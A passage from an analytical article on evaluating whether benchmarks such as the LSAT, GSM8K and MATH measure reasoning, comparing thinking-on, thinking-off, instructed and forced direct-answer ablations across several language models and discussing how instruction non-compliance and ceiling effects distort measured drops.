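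Models may have seen the older questions in training. Ku argues against this, citing the larger models' similar scores on old and new questions. But those scores were measured with thinking on and are so close to 100% that memorization could hardly have raised them. With thinking off, both models did better on the older logical reasoning questions, GPT-5 by 3.3 points and Claude Opus 4 by 6.0. Memorized answers could explain this, but so could chance, since even the larger difference is only about 1.3 standard errors.

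Ku offers a second experiment as support. A small model generated five answers to each new question, and a scorer trained on official LSAT explanations picked the one with the best reasoning. The scorer's picks were 12 points more accurate than a majority vote among the five in logical reasoning, but no more accurate in reading. They beat the model's first answer by 10 points in logical reasoning and 14.8 in reading. Which section gained more therefore depends on the baseline, and the 12-point gain amounts to only six questions.

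### Asking for only the letter

Ku also tested whether the wording of the prompt matters. The minimal prompt contained the question and "What is the answer?" Another gave a five-step method for analysing the question. A third began with "Respond with ONLY the letter of the correct answer". All eight models had thinking on with every prompt.

The letter-only instruction had almost no effect on accuracy here, though it would have been a reasonable way to ablate reasoning in a model from 2023. On the 1,037 older questions, no model's accuracy differed by more than 0.5 points between the minimal prompt and the letter-only prompt. GPT-5 went from 98.8% to 98.6%, and Claude Opus 4 from 97.9% to 97.8%. Turning thinking off lowered their accuracy by 3.4 and 2.5 points, respectively.

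The letter-only instruction only shortened the reply, because the models had already worked through the question in their traces. An answer-only instruction doesn't remove the reasoning of a model that reasons before it replies, however well the model follows it. Counting the tokens in the visible reply would not reveal that reasoning, and an evaluator who had only the letter-only scores might conclude that the LSAT requires none.

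### What the switch removed

The opposite problem may affect the runs with thinking off. Ku does not say which prompt those runs used. The thinking-on scores in the ablation match the scores for the minimal prompt in both sections and on both sets of questions, so the thinking-off runs probably used that prompt too, and it doesn't forbid the model from writing out its reasoning in the reply.

Claude Opus 4 probably also reasoned in its replies when thinking was off. Ku prints its full output for the playing-card question with thinking on. The model evaluated all five options in its trace, then set out the argument and evaluated them again in its reply before answering. If it did the same with thinking off, it lost only the first of two rounds of written reasoning, as Qwen3-32B did on the rectangle question. Its 94.0% in logical reasoning would then be a score with ordinary chain-of-thought,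 and the drop could be larger if it answered directly. GPT-5's reply to the same question gave the letter first and explained it afterwards, so the explanation could not help it choose. If both models kept these habits, turning thinking off removed most of GPT-5's written reasoning and perhaps half of Claude's. That could be one reason why only GPT-5's reading comprehension score fell.

It is also unclear from the paper which model and setting Ku used to test GPT-5 without thinking. Ku reports setting the reasoning effort to "none", but OpenAI's *GPT-5* page lists only "minimal", "low", "medium" and "high". OpenAI introduced "none" as a new option in *Introducing GPT‑5.1 for developers* (2025), and models before GPT-5.1 do not support it, according to Microsoft's *ReasoningEffort type*, a reference page for programmers. Ku may have used "minimal", which could leave some reasoning in place,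 or a later model, in which case the two conditions compare different models.

Adding a run with both thinking off and the letter-only prompt, and counting the tokens in every reply to check compliance, would resolve most of this.

### A small drop near the ceiling

With thinking off, the two models still scored between 88% and 97.5% in every section. Like GPT-4o on MMLU, they had little room to improve (a ceiling effect). GPT-5 missed only 30 of the 633 older logical reasoning questions with thinking off, so thinking could have added at most 4.7 points, and it added 3.8.

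The drop looks very different depending on what one divides it by. These figures are for the older questions.

| Model and section | Wrong, thinking off | Wrong, thinking on | Share of errors removed by thinking | Share of above-chance accuracy lost without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, logical reasoning | 30 | 6 | 80% | 5% |
| GPT-5, reading | 17 | 6 | 65% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4, logical reasoning | 38 | 13 | 66% | 5% |
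| Claude Opus 4, reading | 10 | 9 | 10% | 0.3% |

Ku estimates that GPT-5's overall gain of 3.4 points removes about half of its remaining errors, but by the counts it is closer to three quarters (35 of 47). Both models could answer about 95% of the questions without a thinking trace, and the trace corrected most of the remaining errors, except in Claude Opus 4's reading section.

The small drop may mean that the LSAT needs little written reasoning, or that the test is too easy to tell. These two models clearly don't need a separate trace for most of these questions. Whether they need any written reasoning is still open, because their replies may have contained some. The result also doesn't show whether the questions require inference, since the models could have reasoned without writing it down or used shortcuts.

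The ceiling effect distorts the comparison between sections most. When a model misses only a few questions in each section, the difference between them mostly reflects how many unusually hard questions each happens to contain. Telling the model not to reason could lower its logical reasoning score more simply because more of those questions are hard for it, even if reading comprehension questions of equal difficulty depended on thinking just as much.

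Weaker models, whose accuracy has more room to change, show no such contrast between the sections. Sprague and colleagues included both LSAT sections in their 2024 experiments. Averaged over their 14 models, accuracy in logical reasoning was 65.9% with direct answers and 65.2% with chain-of-thought. In reading comprehension it was 73.5% and 73.2%. GPT-4o showed the reverse of Ku's pattern, dropping 3.4 points in logical reasoning and 6.7 in reading comprehension.

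The 2023 results in *AGIEval* are no more consistent. GPT-4 scored 80.6% in logical reasoning both with and without chain-of-thought, and did slightly worse in reading comprehension with it. *AGIEval* warns that chat models may write out reasoning steps unasked, which would hide any drop from not asking for them. With chain-of-thought, text-davinci-003, an older text-completion model, gained 2.5 points in logical reasoning and lost 7.1 in reading comprehension. When the prompt included five worked examples, chain-of-thought lowered its scores by 9.2 points in logical reasoning and 6.3 in reading comprehension.

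A ceiling effect can't explain these small drops. One possibility is that older models' chain-of-thought was too poor to help with arguments of this kind, while newer models learned in training to reason at length and catch their own mistakes. Ku's smallest models fit that explanation. They write long traces in the same format as DeepSeek-R1 but score below 64% on both sets of questions. On the playing-card question, the Llama version's trace alternates between two wrong options for pages. Ku concludes that a thinking phase is "necessary but not sufficient" for high performance. The small models' scores support "not sufficient", but GPT-5's 95.5% on the older questions without thinking is hard to reconcile with "necessary".

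### Saturated logic benchmarks

Leading models have little room left to improve on the LSAT, as on many other tests. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated when the best models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest observed. They found that 29 of 60 language benchmarks were saturated. They call a benchmark stagnated when the best models' scores are indistinguishable but still well below the ceiling. On a stagnated benchmark, a new kind of model may still lead to distinguishable scores.

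Akhtar and colleagues' saturation index is exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best models divided by the standard error of that gap. A value near 1 means the models are indistinguishable. Ku's scores on the older questions give about 0.8, which Akhtar and colleagues class as high. But this result depends heavily on the sample size. To keep very large benchmarks from dominating, they use the square root of the number of questions, so 1,037 questions count as 32. With the full count, the index for the LSAT falls below 0.01, their lowest class. When they made the same change across their own data, only 18% of benchmarks stayed in the same class, though the ranking was mostly preserved.

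Logic benchmarks in particular have lost much of their power to separate models. *HyperLogic* (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on 200 questions from each of seven older sets. On five of them, the three models scored within 3 points of each other. Scores on three sets were between 97% and 100%. On FOLIO they were between 84.5% and 86%, but the lost marks may reflect errors in the answer key rather than in the models' reasoning. The paper cites an audit that found 42.5% of FOLIO's logical translations incorrect, and correcting the labels changed measured accuracy by 11 to 23 points.

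All of those scores are with maximum reasoning, so they don't show how much they would drop without it. Saturation makes it hard to rank models, but a reasoning ablation compares a model with itself. A benchmark on which a model scored 99% with reasoning and 50% without would be excellent for an ablation, even though it would be useless for ranking. On the LSAT, however, the score without reasoning was already about 95%, which left little room for reasoning to raise it.

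A harder test leaves more room for scores to drop, provided that models can solve enough of it. *HyperLogic* introduces a set of 195 Chinese logic problems on which the same three models scored between 45.6% and 77.6%. Part of the spread comes from strict scoring, since a model must get every sub-question right and there are nearly five per problem. The range is 67.2% to 92.6% when sub-questions are scored separately. A still harder set of 100 problems is too hard for this purpose. No model solved more than 16% of them without tools, even at its highest reasoning setting, so an ablation would have little room to lower scores, as on the LSAT's analytical puzzles.

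## Models that keep reasoning when told not to

Ku's LSAT study did not examine what the models wrote with thinking off, so it left open how much they still reasoned. In October 2026, Lei and colleagues checked for written reasoning in about half a million replies they had collected from six models on six benchmarks. They found that models often kept reasoning when told not to, a tendency they call thinking inertia. They looked only at what the models wrote, so their results don't cover latent reasoning.

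### Three unreliable signs that reasoning has stopped

A disabled thinking mode, the lack of a separate trace, and a short reply are not good evidence that a model answered directly, though evaluators tend to treat them as if they were.

Turning thinking mode off can move the reasoning into the reply, as happened with Qwen3-32B and the rectangle. How developers train the setting helps explain why. *Llama-Nemotron* (2025) describes models trained on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one with reasoning and one without. The response labelled "detailed thinking off" came from an ordinary chat model, and chat models usually write out their working in mathematics. A model trained on such pairs learns to reply like a chat model when thinking is off, so it may still reason in its reply.

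These replies can be very long. *Path-Lock Expert* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-4B on problems from the AIME, a mathematics competition. The model's responses averaged 16,466 tokens with thinking on and 12,506 with thinking off. Words such as "wait" and "hmm", a common marker of reflection, fell from 98 per response to 0.17. An evaluator who counted only those words would conclude that the reasoning had almost stopped. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) also reports leftover reasoning on general-knowledge questions, which a better training recipe reduced but did not eliminate.

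An evaluator who finds no reasoning trace may have searched for the wrong marker. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) reports that the prompt template for Olmo-3-7B-Instruct ignores the thinking switch. The model then reasons but writes only the marker that closes a trace, so a search for the opening marker finds nothing.

A response's length is a poor guide to whether the model reasoned. A single equation of a few tokens may be the whole solution, while a long response may do little to solve the problem. When Lei and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Flash whether Eve was involved in an incestuous relationship, it wrote 137 words about the moral value of humanity's survival before answering yes.

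### Measuring the reasoning that remains

Lei and colleagues divide a reply into the final answer and the text before it, and apply three measures to that text. They illustrate the measures with the question "42 + 79 = ?". The replies below are invented.

The Empty-Thinking Rate is the percentage of replies that contain only the answer in the permitted format. A reply of "121" counts, but "The correct answer is 121" does not, although it contains no reasoning.

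Question–Pre-answer Relevance measures how closely the text relates to the question. A language model converts the question and the text into vectors q and t, and the score is the cosine of the angle between them,

(q · t) / (‖q‖ ‖t‖),

or 0 if there is no text. "This is a sum of two whole numbers" would score higher than "The correct answer is", but neither contains a calculation.

The Explicit Inference Rate is the percentage of replies in which a judge, GPT-5.5, finds at least one inferential step, such as a computation, a comparison or the elimination of an option. "40 + 70 = 110 and 2 + 9 = 11, so 121" would count even if the sum were wrong. The rate is the most useful of the three measures for a reasoning ablation because it shows how often the ablation visibly failed.

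Five people labelled a sample of 600 replies and agreed with GPT-5.5 about explicit inference 98.8% of the time on average. A third of those replies had no text to judge, so agreement on them was automatic. Agreement on the rest was still about 98%.

### The six conditions

| Condition | Thinking mode | Added wording |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking on | on | none |
| Thinking off | off | none |
| Step by step | off | "Think step by step." |
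| Soft | off | "A very short lead-in is allowed, but do not explain." |
| Strict | off | "Give the final answer directly without any reasoning." |
| Begun answer | off | the model's reply starts with "The answer is" and an open answer box |

The models were Qwen3 in three sizes (4, 32 and 235 billion parameters), DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash. The begun-answer condition included only the Qwen and DeepSeek models. Of the benchmarks, BoolQ and StrategyQA have yes-or-no questions, MMLU and MMLU-Pro are multiple choice, and GSM8K and MATH (a set of competition problems) require free-form answers.

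### How often the instructions worked

When the models had thinking off and no further instruction, GPT-5.5 classified 5% of replies to yes-or-no questions, 46% of replies to multiple-choice questions and 99.7% of free answers as containing explicit inference. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash the figure for free answers was 99.9%. The strict instruction lowered the rates to 0.1% for yes-or-no questions, 5% for multiple-choice questions and 62% for free answers. These rates pool all six models, but most of the replies come from the two smaller Qwen models, which answered every question while the others answered samples.

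On the free-answer benchmarks, the strict instruction raised the share of answer-only replies from almost none to roughly 40% and lowered accuracy by about 15 percentage points, averaged over the five models whose thinking can be turned off completely. The models were split, which these averages don't show. The accuracy changes below are in percentage points, relative to runs with thinking off and without the instruction.

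| Model | GSM8K, answer-only | GSM8K, change in accuracy | MATH, answer-only | MATH, change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0% | +0.1 | 2% | +0.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 93% | −49.0 | 27% | −6.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.5% | +0.9 | 1% | −1.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 87% | −25.1 | 61% | −16.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | −22.7 | 99.8% | −28.5 |

Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-235B almost always kept reasoning when told not to, and their accuracy barely fell. The other three models often answered directly, as instructed, and their accuracy fell. Qwen3-32B answered directly on most of GSM8K but kept reasoning on most of MATH, so it lost 49 points on GSM8K and only 6 on MATH, even though MATH has harder problems.

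The soft instruction was sometimes more effective than the strict one. It lowered Qwen3-235B's accuracy on GSM8K from 95.3% to 86.4%, whereas accuracy under the strict instruction was 96.2%. Qwen3-4B showed the same pattern. Both models presumably wrote out less reasoning under the soft instruction, even though it allowed some text and the strict one allowed none.

Instructions to reason can fail as well. When Lei and colleagues asked Qwen3-32B to think step by step, it still gave only an answer, with no reasoning, for 38% of BoolQ questions. GPT-5.4 also answered most yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions directly. If an evaluator uses such a prompt for the "with reasoning" score, the drop will be too small because the model reasoned too little in that condition, so both conditions need a compliance check.

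Beginning the answer for the model did not reliably stop it from writing more. Lei and colleagues let these replies run for up to 8,192 tokens, and only 60% of the free-answer replies contained the answer alone. Qwen3-4B typically filled in the box and then worked through the problem. Qwen3-235B put a whole calculation in the box on one GSM8K question, and a third of DeepSeek's replies had no usable answer in the first box. Only the first box counted towards accuracy, so reasoning after it could not raise the score. On free-answer questions, the four models' average accuracy fell from 83.8% with thinking off to 32.8%. Putting the same opening words at the end of the user's message instead had little effect.

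### The same questions in different answer spaces

GSM8K and BoolQ differ in far more than their answer spaces, so the comparison above doesn't show that the answer space matters. To isolate its effect, Lei and colleagues rewrote MMLU and MMLU-Pro questions with numerical answers in two ways, as yes-or-no questions about whether a proposed answer is correct and as free-answer questions without the options.

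With thinking off, Qwen3-32B wrote explicit inference in 37% of replies to the yes-or-no version, 87% to the original and 90% to the free-answer version. The set of allowed answers therefore changes how much a model writes even when the problem is the same. Lei and colleagues suggest that checking a proposed answer needs less intermediate computation than producing one.

They also ran the rewritten questions with the strict instruction, which shows how the answer space affects a measured fall in accuracy.

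| Model and form | Thinking off | Strict | Fall in accuracy | Answer-only under strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, yes or no | 81.2% | 60.4% | 20.8 points | 99% |
| Qwen3-4B, options | 72.1% | 53.8% | 18.3 points | 63% |
| Qwen3-4B, free answer | 50.3% | 48.6% | 1.7 points | 13% |
| Qwen3-32B, yes or no | 78.9% | 69.6% | 9.3 points | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B, options | 77.8% | 52.9% | 24.9 points | 94% |
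| Qwen3-32B, free answer | 52.6% | 40.4% | 12.2 points | 83% |

Telling Qwen3-4B not to reason lowered its score by 21 points on the yes-or-no questions and by 2 points on the free-answer versions of the same problems. The model stopped writing out its reasoning on nearly all of the yes-or-no questions but on few of the free-answer ones. That more likely explains the gap than the yes-or-no questions requiring far more reasoning.

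Qwen3-32B mostly followed the instruction not to reason in all three forms, but its accuracy still fell by different amounts. Other sources of bias remain even when compliance is equal, including the chance of guessing correctly and the help that answer options give. Without options, a model can't check whether its result is on the list, and an answer that differs from the key only by rounding counts as wrong.

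### What this does to a comparison between benchmarks

Qwen3-235B shows how badly unequal compliance can distort a contrast. The drop here is accuracy with thinking on minus accuracy under the strict instruction.

| Benchmark | Answer space | Thinking on | Strict | Drop | Answer-only under strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | yes or no | 89.2% | 90.7% | −1.5 | 100% |
| StrategyQA | yes or no | 83.3% | 74.4% | 8.9 | 99.9% |
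| MMLU | options | 88.3% | 85.1% | 3.2 | 90% |
| MMLU-Pro | options | 82.0% | 76.3% | 5.7 | 54% |
| GSM8K | free answer | 94.2% | 96.2% | −2.0 | 0.5% |
| MATH | free answer | 73.3% | 74.1% | −0.8 | 1% |

With thinking off, the model gave answer-only replies to nearly all StrategyQA questions but almost no mathematics questions, so the setting removed hardly any reasoning in mathematics. The drops in accuracy are therefore not evidence that competition mathematics requires less reasoning than StrategyQA. When Lei and colleagues began the answer for this model, its accuracy on the two mathematics benchmarks together was 41%, compared with about 86% with thinking off.

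For the same reason, the drops in score on a yes-or-no logic test and a free-answer mathematics test under one prompt are not directly comparable. The error exaggerates how much the logic test depends on reasoning relative to mathematics, which favors the result its designers would hope for.

The table also shows why StrategyQA needs a thinking-on baseline. Lei and colleagues report that accuracy on StrategyQA's yes-or-no questions stayed nearly flat at around 85%, but they were comparing thinking off with the soft and strict instructions. Most models already answered these questions directly once thinking was off, so the instructions had little reasoning left to remove. Qwen3-235B's score fell from 83.3% to 75.4% when they turned thinking off, before they added any instruction.

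A model's compliance can differ even between benchmarks with the same answer space. Under the strict instruction, 90% of Qwen3-235B's replies on MMLU contained only the answer, compared with 54% on MMLU-Pro, so the difference between its drops on the two benchmarks probably understates how much more MMLU-Pro depends on written working. Compliance also varies by subject, and the pattern differs between models. On MMLU's 895 questions about moral scenarios, with thinking off, Qwen3-32B always gave only the answer and Qwen3-4B never did.

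Two subjects within MMLU, however, come close to a fair test. Formal logic has 126 questions on topics such as truth tables and symbolic notation. Logical fallacies has 163, many of which ask for the name or definition of a fallacy. Questions in both subjects have four options. Under the strict instruction, both of the smaller Qwen models replied with only an answer to every one of these questions.

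| Subject and model | Thinking on | Thinking off | Strict | Drop, thinking off | Drop, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal logic, Qwen3-4B | 81.7% | 73.0% | 58.7% | 8.7 | 23.0 |
| Formal logic, Qwen3-32B | 94.4% | 85.7% | 65.9% | 8.7 | 28.5 |
| Logical fallacies, Qwen3-4B | 84.0% | 80.4% | 82.2% | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| Logical fallacies, Qwen3-32B | 87.7% | 86.5% | 86.5% | 1.2 | 1.2 |

With thinking turned off, the contrast between formal logic and fallacies is 5 points for Qwen3-4B and 7.5 for Qwen3-32B. Adding the strict instruction raises it to 21 and 27 points. Without that instruction, the models still wrote more than the answer in over 90% of formal logic replies, so turning thinking off alone left most of the effect unmeasured. Each contrast probably has a standard error of around 5 points because there are so few questions, but the 21- and 27-point contrasts are much larger than that.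 They show that these models depend on written steps far more for formal logic than for fallacies, but they don't show whether the models need the steps for inference or for bookkeeping.

### Models without an off switch

The lowest thinking setting on Gemini 3 Flash is "minimal", and the model never replied with only an answer on any benchmark, even under the strict instruction. Its accuracy rose by 7 to 22 points on the four benchmarks without yes-or-no questions, possibly because the strict instruction made it put its answer in the required box more often. Across the first five conditions, 13% of Gemini's replies had no boxed answer, compared with less than 1% for GPT-5.4, DeepSeek and Qwen3-235B.

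Such a model's reasoning can still be reduced, but this is only a partial ablation. Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents*, had teams of models play a survival game that rewards joint action. When they set Gemini 3.1 Pro to the lowest reasoning level its interface offers, its coordination score fell from 17.5% to 9.7% of the maximum. The fall shows that the removed reasoning helped, but not how far the score would fall with no reasoning at all.

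Some models, such as Qwen3-4B-Instruct, have no thinking mode to turn off but reason at length anyway. Wang, Yang and colleagues describe Qwen3-4B-Instruct as having no direct-answer path, and its replies to AIME problems averaged 9,932 tokens. It solved 63% of them, close to the 68% that Qwen3-4B solved with thinking on. An evaluator who used the Instruct model as the version "without reasoning" would measure a drop of only 5 percentage points, even though that model had reasoned at length.

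With open models, an evaluator can try to turn reasoning off by starting the reply with a thinking block that is already closed. *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a survey, describes versions where the block is empty or says only that the model has finished thinking. But *When to Continue Thinking* (2025) reports that models can still produce reasoning steps after such an opening.

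Even when a setting turns off a model's reasoning, the model may just reason somewhere else. Tessera and colleagues could turn reasoning off completely in Gemma 4 31B, which also kept a scratchpad of private notes carried from one turn to the next. With reasoning off, its average scratchpad entry grew from 153 to 228 characters, and the share of entries with words such as "will", "next" or "then" rose from 37% to 74%. Its scores still fell, so the notes made up for only part of the loss at best. A check that an agent has complied therefore has to cover its notes and messages as well as its replies.

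## Asking for a direct answer and forcing one give different drops

Models often keep reasoning when told not to. In November 2026 Ariel and colleagues tested how much this distorts a measured drop by collecting both requested and forced direct answers from the same models on the same questions. For the most accurate model they tested, the drop on competition mathematics was about six times as large with forced answers as with requested ones.

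### Three answers to every question

The main panel had 29 open-weight models of up to 35 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral, Phi and Qwen families. The researchers repeated the whole experiment on six larger open-weight models, and used a sample of the questions to repeat it on Qwen4-Max. They turned off thinking mode in Qwen4-Max and in every panel model that had it.

They used GSM8K, the 398 competition math problems in MATH-500 that have numeric answers, and 25 logic and language tasks from BIG-Bench Hard. To test their findings, they held back a fourth benchmark, HotpotQA, until they had finished all other analyses. Its questions require combining facts from several Wikipedia passages.

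Small changes in a prompt can change accuracy, so they randomly drew 24 prompt templates that differed in wording and layout, and averaged each model's drop across them. Each model answered every question three times under each template. The chain-of-thought prompt ended with "Let's think step by step." The requested-answer prompt asked for only the final answer, without working. They forced the third answer as follows.

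1. The evaluator sends the same message as for a requested answer.
2. The evaluator writes the start of the model's reply, `\boxed{`, which is the typesetting command that opens a box around the final answer.
3. The model continues from there for at most 16 tokens (64 on HotpotQA, where some answers are long names). On GSM8K and BIG-Bench Hard it also has to stop at the first closing brace. On MATH-500 it doesn't, because a fraction such as `\frac{14}{3}` contains braces of its own.
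4. A scoring program reads the answer from the box.

In one MATH-500 problem, the task is to find which number to multiply 10 by to get the same result as dividing it by 2/3. The answer is 3/2. With chain-of-thought, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote 218 tokens and got it right. When asked for only the answer, it still explained that dividing by a fraction means multiplying by its reciprocal, and reached 3/2 after 84 tokens. When forced to answer directly, it wrote "10 × 3/2" in the box, which counted as wrong.

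### How often the requested answers contained reasoning

Ariel and colleagues call a requested answer long if it exceeds 16 tokens, the limit for most forced answers. They define w as the share of a model's requested answers that are long. To find out what the long answers contained, they had Claude Opus 5 check a random sample of 2,525 requested answers for a step not already stated in the question. Its ratings agreed with those of two human raters about as well as the raters agreed with each other.

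| | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long requested answers (w), average over models | 43% | 43% | 32% |
| Long answers that contained a reasoning step | 63% | 68% | 44% |
| Implied share of all requested answers with reasoning | 27% | 29% | 14% |

At most 1% of short answers contained a reasoning step, so on these three benchmarks w is an upper limit on how often a model reasoned. Most of the other long answers only added text, such as a restatement of the question. Lei and colleagues' Explicit Inference Rate measures reasoning more directly, but it requires a judge, while w requires only counting tokens.

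Individual models differed widely from these averages, with w ranging from 0% to 100% on GSM8K. Among the larger models, w did not consistently rise or fall with size. It was 27% for Llama 3.1 8B, 41% for Llama 3.1 70B, and close to 0% for a Mistral model with 675 billion parameters.

The long answers were also much more accurate than forced ones. On the MATH-500 questions that models answered at length, requested answers were right 38.0% of the time, compared with 17.7% for forced answers and 46.9% for chain-of-thought. On the questions they answered briefly, the accuracy of requested and forced answers was closer, at 24.3% and 27.9%.

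### The effect on the drop

When asked for direct answers, Qwen4-Max still wrote long ones for 79% of the MATH-500 questions. These often included reasoning, since all 80 of its long answers in the judged sample, which also covered GSM8K, contained a reasoning step. Its score dropped by 2.7 points (95% interval 1.5 to 3.9) when it was asked for direct answers and by 16.0 points (12.5 to 19.5) when it was forced to give them. An evaluator who only requested direct answers might wrongly conclude that the model hardly needs written reasoning for competition mathematics.

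If every model reasoned equally often when asked for a direct answer, asking instead of forcing would shrink all the drops in a similar way and might leave the order of the models unchanged. To test this, the researchers compared every pair of models in the panel and recorded which had the larger drop. Switching from requested to forced answers reversed the order of 21% of pairs on MATH-500, 20% on GSM8K, and 18% on BIG-Bench Hard. Changing only the template reversed 4% to 8%. Not all the reversals were near-ties. On MATH-500, 314 pairs had drops more than 5 points apart with both kinds of answer, and 50 of those pairs changed order.

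The choice between requested and forced answers also changed some general claims, such as whether the drop grows with model size. Eight series in the panel contained models that differed only in size. On MATH-500, the drop grew with size in seven of these series when it was measured against requested answers, but in only four when it was measured against forced answers.

### One reworded sentence

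The researchers also reran the two mathematics benchmarks with four wordings of the sentence that asks for the final answer, keeping the rest of the prompt the same. On GSM8K, average requested accuracy exceeded forced accuracy by 8.0, 17.8, 6.8 and 12.9 points. Forced accuracy hardly changed, so rewording that one sentence could change the average drop measured with requested answers by about 11 points.

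Changes in how often the models reasoned (w) explain most of this. For 13 models on GSM8K and 15 on MATH-500, w varied by at least 20 percentage points across the wordings, and requested accuracy rose with w for all of them. Rewording the request reversed the ranking of 13% of model pairs on GSM8K with requested answers and 1% with forced answers.

The models still gave long answers a third of the time under a stricter instruction: "Give only the final answer. Do not show any working under any circumstances." With no instruction about working, almost every GSM8K answer was long, and switching to forced answers reversed half of the pairs.

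Examples can suppress reasoning more effectively than instructions. When the prompt included five solved GSM8K questions that showed only the answers, w fell from 43.7% to 4.0%. Requested accuracy fell by 5.7 points, but forced accuracy rose by 2.9. The examples seem to have helped the models slightly while suppressing their reasoning. Measuring only requested accuracy would therefore have suggested that examples hurt performance.

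### Correcting for long answers

Ariel and colleagues derive a formula that links the two drops. Let C be a model's accuracy with chain-of-thought, R its accuracy when asked for a direct answer, and F its accuracy when forced to give one. The drop is C − R when the model is asked and C − F when it is forced.

Suppose that long requested answers are right as often as chain-of-thought answers to the same questions, and short ones as often as forced answers. The questions answered at length then add nothing to C − R, and the whole drop comes from the share 1 − w that the model answered briefly:

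C − R = (1 − w)(C_short − F_short),

where C_short and F_short are the accuracies on those questions alone. If chain-of-thought also helps as much on those questions as on the benchmark as a whole, then C_short − F_short equals C − F, and

C − R = (1 − w)(C − F).

On a sample of 100 MATH-500 questions, Qwen4-Max scored 98.9% with chain-of-thought and 83.9% when forced to answer directly, a drop of 15.0 points. When it was only asked to answer directly, 76% of its answers were still long. Since the other 24% were short, the formula predicts that asking would lower the score by 0.24 × 15.0 = 3.6 points. The measured drop was 3.3 points.

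An evaluator who has asked for direct answers but not forced them could try to estimate the forced drop by rearranging the formula to (C − R)/(1 − w). Ariel and colleagues do not use the formula this way. Here the estimate is 3.3/0.24, or about 14 points, close to the measured 15.0. But dividing by 0.24 multiplies any error in the requested drop by about four, and the estimate becomes useless as w approaches 100%.

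### Where the correction fails

The correction should put models in the order of their requested drops. On MATH-500 it came close, cutting the number of misordered pairs from 84 to 24 out of 406. On GSM8K it cut the number only from 83 to 48, partly because some slightly wordy answers count as reasoning under the 16-token cutoff. With a 32-token cutoff, the number fell to 21.

It failed on HotpotQA, where it left 88 pairs in the wrong order, compared with 84 without it. Chain-of-thought hardly helped on that benchmark (the median drop was 0.7 points), so small differences were enough to reorder models. Length was also a poor sign of reasoning, since a long answer might just be a long name. Only 20% of answers over 16 tokens contained a reasoning step. Raising the cutoff to 64 tokens didn't help, because it missed 87% of the answers that contained a reasoning step.

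The assumption about long answers is only roughly true even in mathematics. In the median model on MATH-500, long requested answers closed 47% of the gap between forced and chain-of-thought accuracy. For a model with a forced drop of 40 points and a w of 43%, the formula predicts a requested drop of 23 points, but the drop will be 32 points if the model's long answers close only 47% of the gap. The correction can therefore rank models mostly correctly and still misestimate the size of their drops.

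The assumption about short answers can fail too. Qwen3.5-122B, one of the larger models, almost never gave a long answer on GSM8K when asked for a direct one, so the formula predicts nearly equal drops. But the drop was 56.8 points with requested answers and 45.8 with forced ones, because the model's short requested answers were less accurate than its forced answers to the same questions.

### From ranking models to ranking benchmarks

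All of these comparisons rank models on one benchmark. Testing whether a logic benchmark measures reasoning requires comparing one model's drops across benchmarks. Ariel and colleagues do not make that comparison, so what follows is an inference from the drops they report. The figures for Qwen4-Max come from 100 questions per benchmark, and those for Llama 3.1 70B come from the full sets.

| | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard | HotpotQA |
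|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen4-Max, long requested answers | 76% | 76% | 39% | 1% |
| Qwen4-Max, drop against requested | 1.4 | 3.3 | 8.0 | 2.4 |
| Qwen4-Max, drop against forced | 6.1 | 15.0 | 16.2 | 2.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, long requested answers | 41% | 8% | 20% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, drop against requested | 38.8 | 40.9 | 20.8 | 2.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, drop against forced | 60.6 | 42.9 | 20.8 | 1.7 |

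When Qwen4-Max is asked for a direct answer, its score drops more than twice as much on BIG-Bench Hard as on MATH-500, suggesting that it relies on reasoning more for BIG-Bench Hard. When it is forced to answer directly, the two drops are nearly equal. When only asked, the model still wrote out its working, and it did so twice as often on MATH-500, which hid more of the drop there. Forcing the answer also reverses which of GSM8K and HotpotQA has the larger drop, though with only 100 questions each, that reversal could be partly luck.

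The figures for Llama 3.1 70B are more reliable. Its drop was 2 points smaller on GSM8K than on MATH-500 when it was asked for a direct answer, but 18 points larger when it was forced to give one. The model gave long answers to 41% of GSM8K questions but only 8% of MATH-500 questions.

The correction formula gives a rough estimate of how large the effect of unequal compliance can be. If two benchmarks have the same forced drop G, and the model's share of long answers is w1 on the first and w2 on the second, its requested drops will differ by (w2 − w1)G. Qwen4-Max's forced drops on BIG-Bench Hard and MATH-500 average 15.6 points, and its shares of long answers differ by 0.37, so the formula gives a spurious contrast of about 6 points. The measured contrast was 4.7 points.

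Differences in difficulty are likely to make the problem worse, because models reasoned unprompted more often on harder questions. For each 10-point increase in difficulty, measured by how often the other models' forced answers were wrong, the odds of a long answer rose by 11% on both mathematics benchmarks. Asking for direct answers may therefore understate the drop more on a harder benchmark. Claims such as "MMLU-Pro needs more reasoning than MMLU" are open to this error whenever models were only asked to answer directly, not forced to.

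A large difference between types of task can appear with both methods. In BIG-Bench Hard, the drop was larger on algorithmic tasks than on language tasks by 14.5 points when models were asked for a direct answer, and by 18.2 points when they were forced to give one. Differences of a few points are much less likely to hold under both methods.

### The case against forcing

Forcing a direct answer seems better for this test than asking for one, because it leaves almost no room for written reasoning and depends little on how the request is worded. But writing the start of the model's reply and cutting the reply short can change its answers in other ways.

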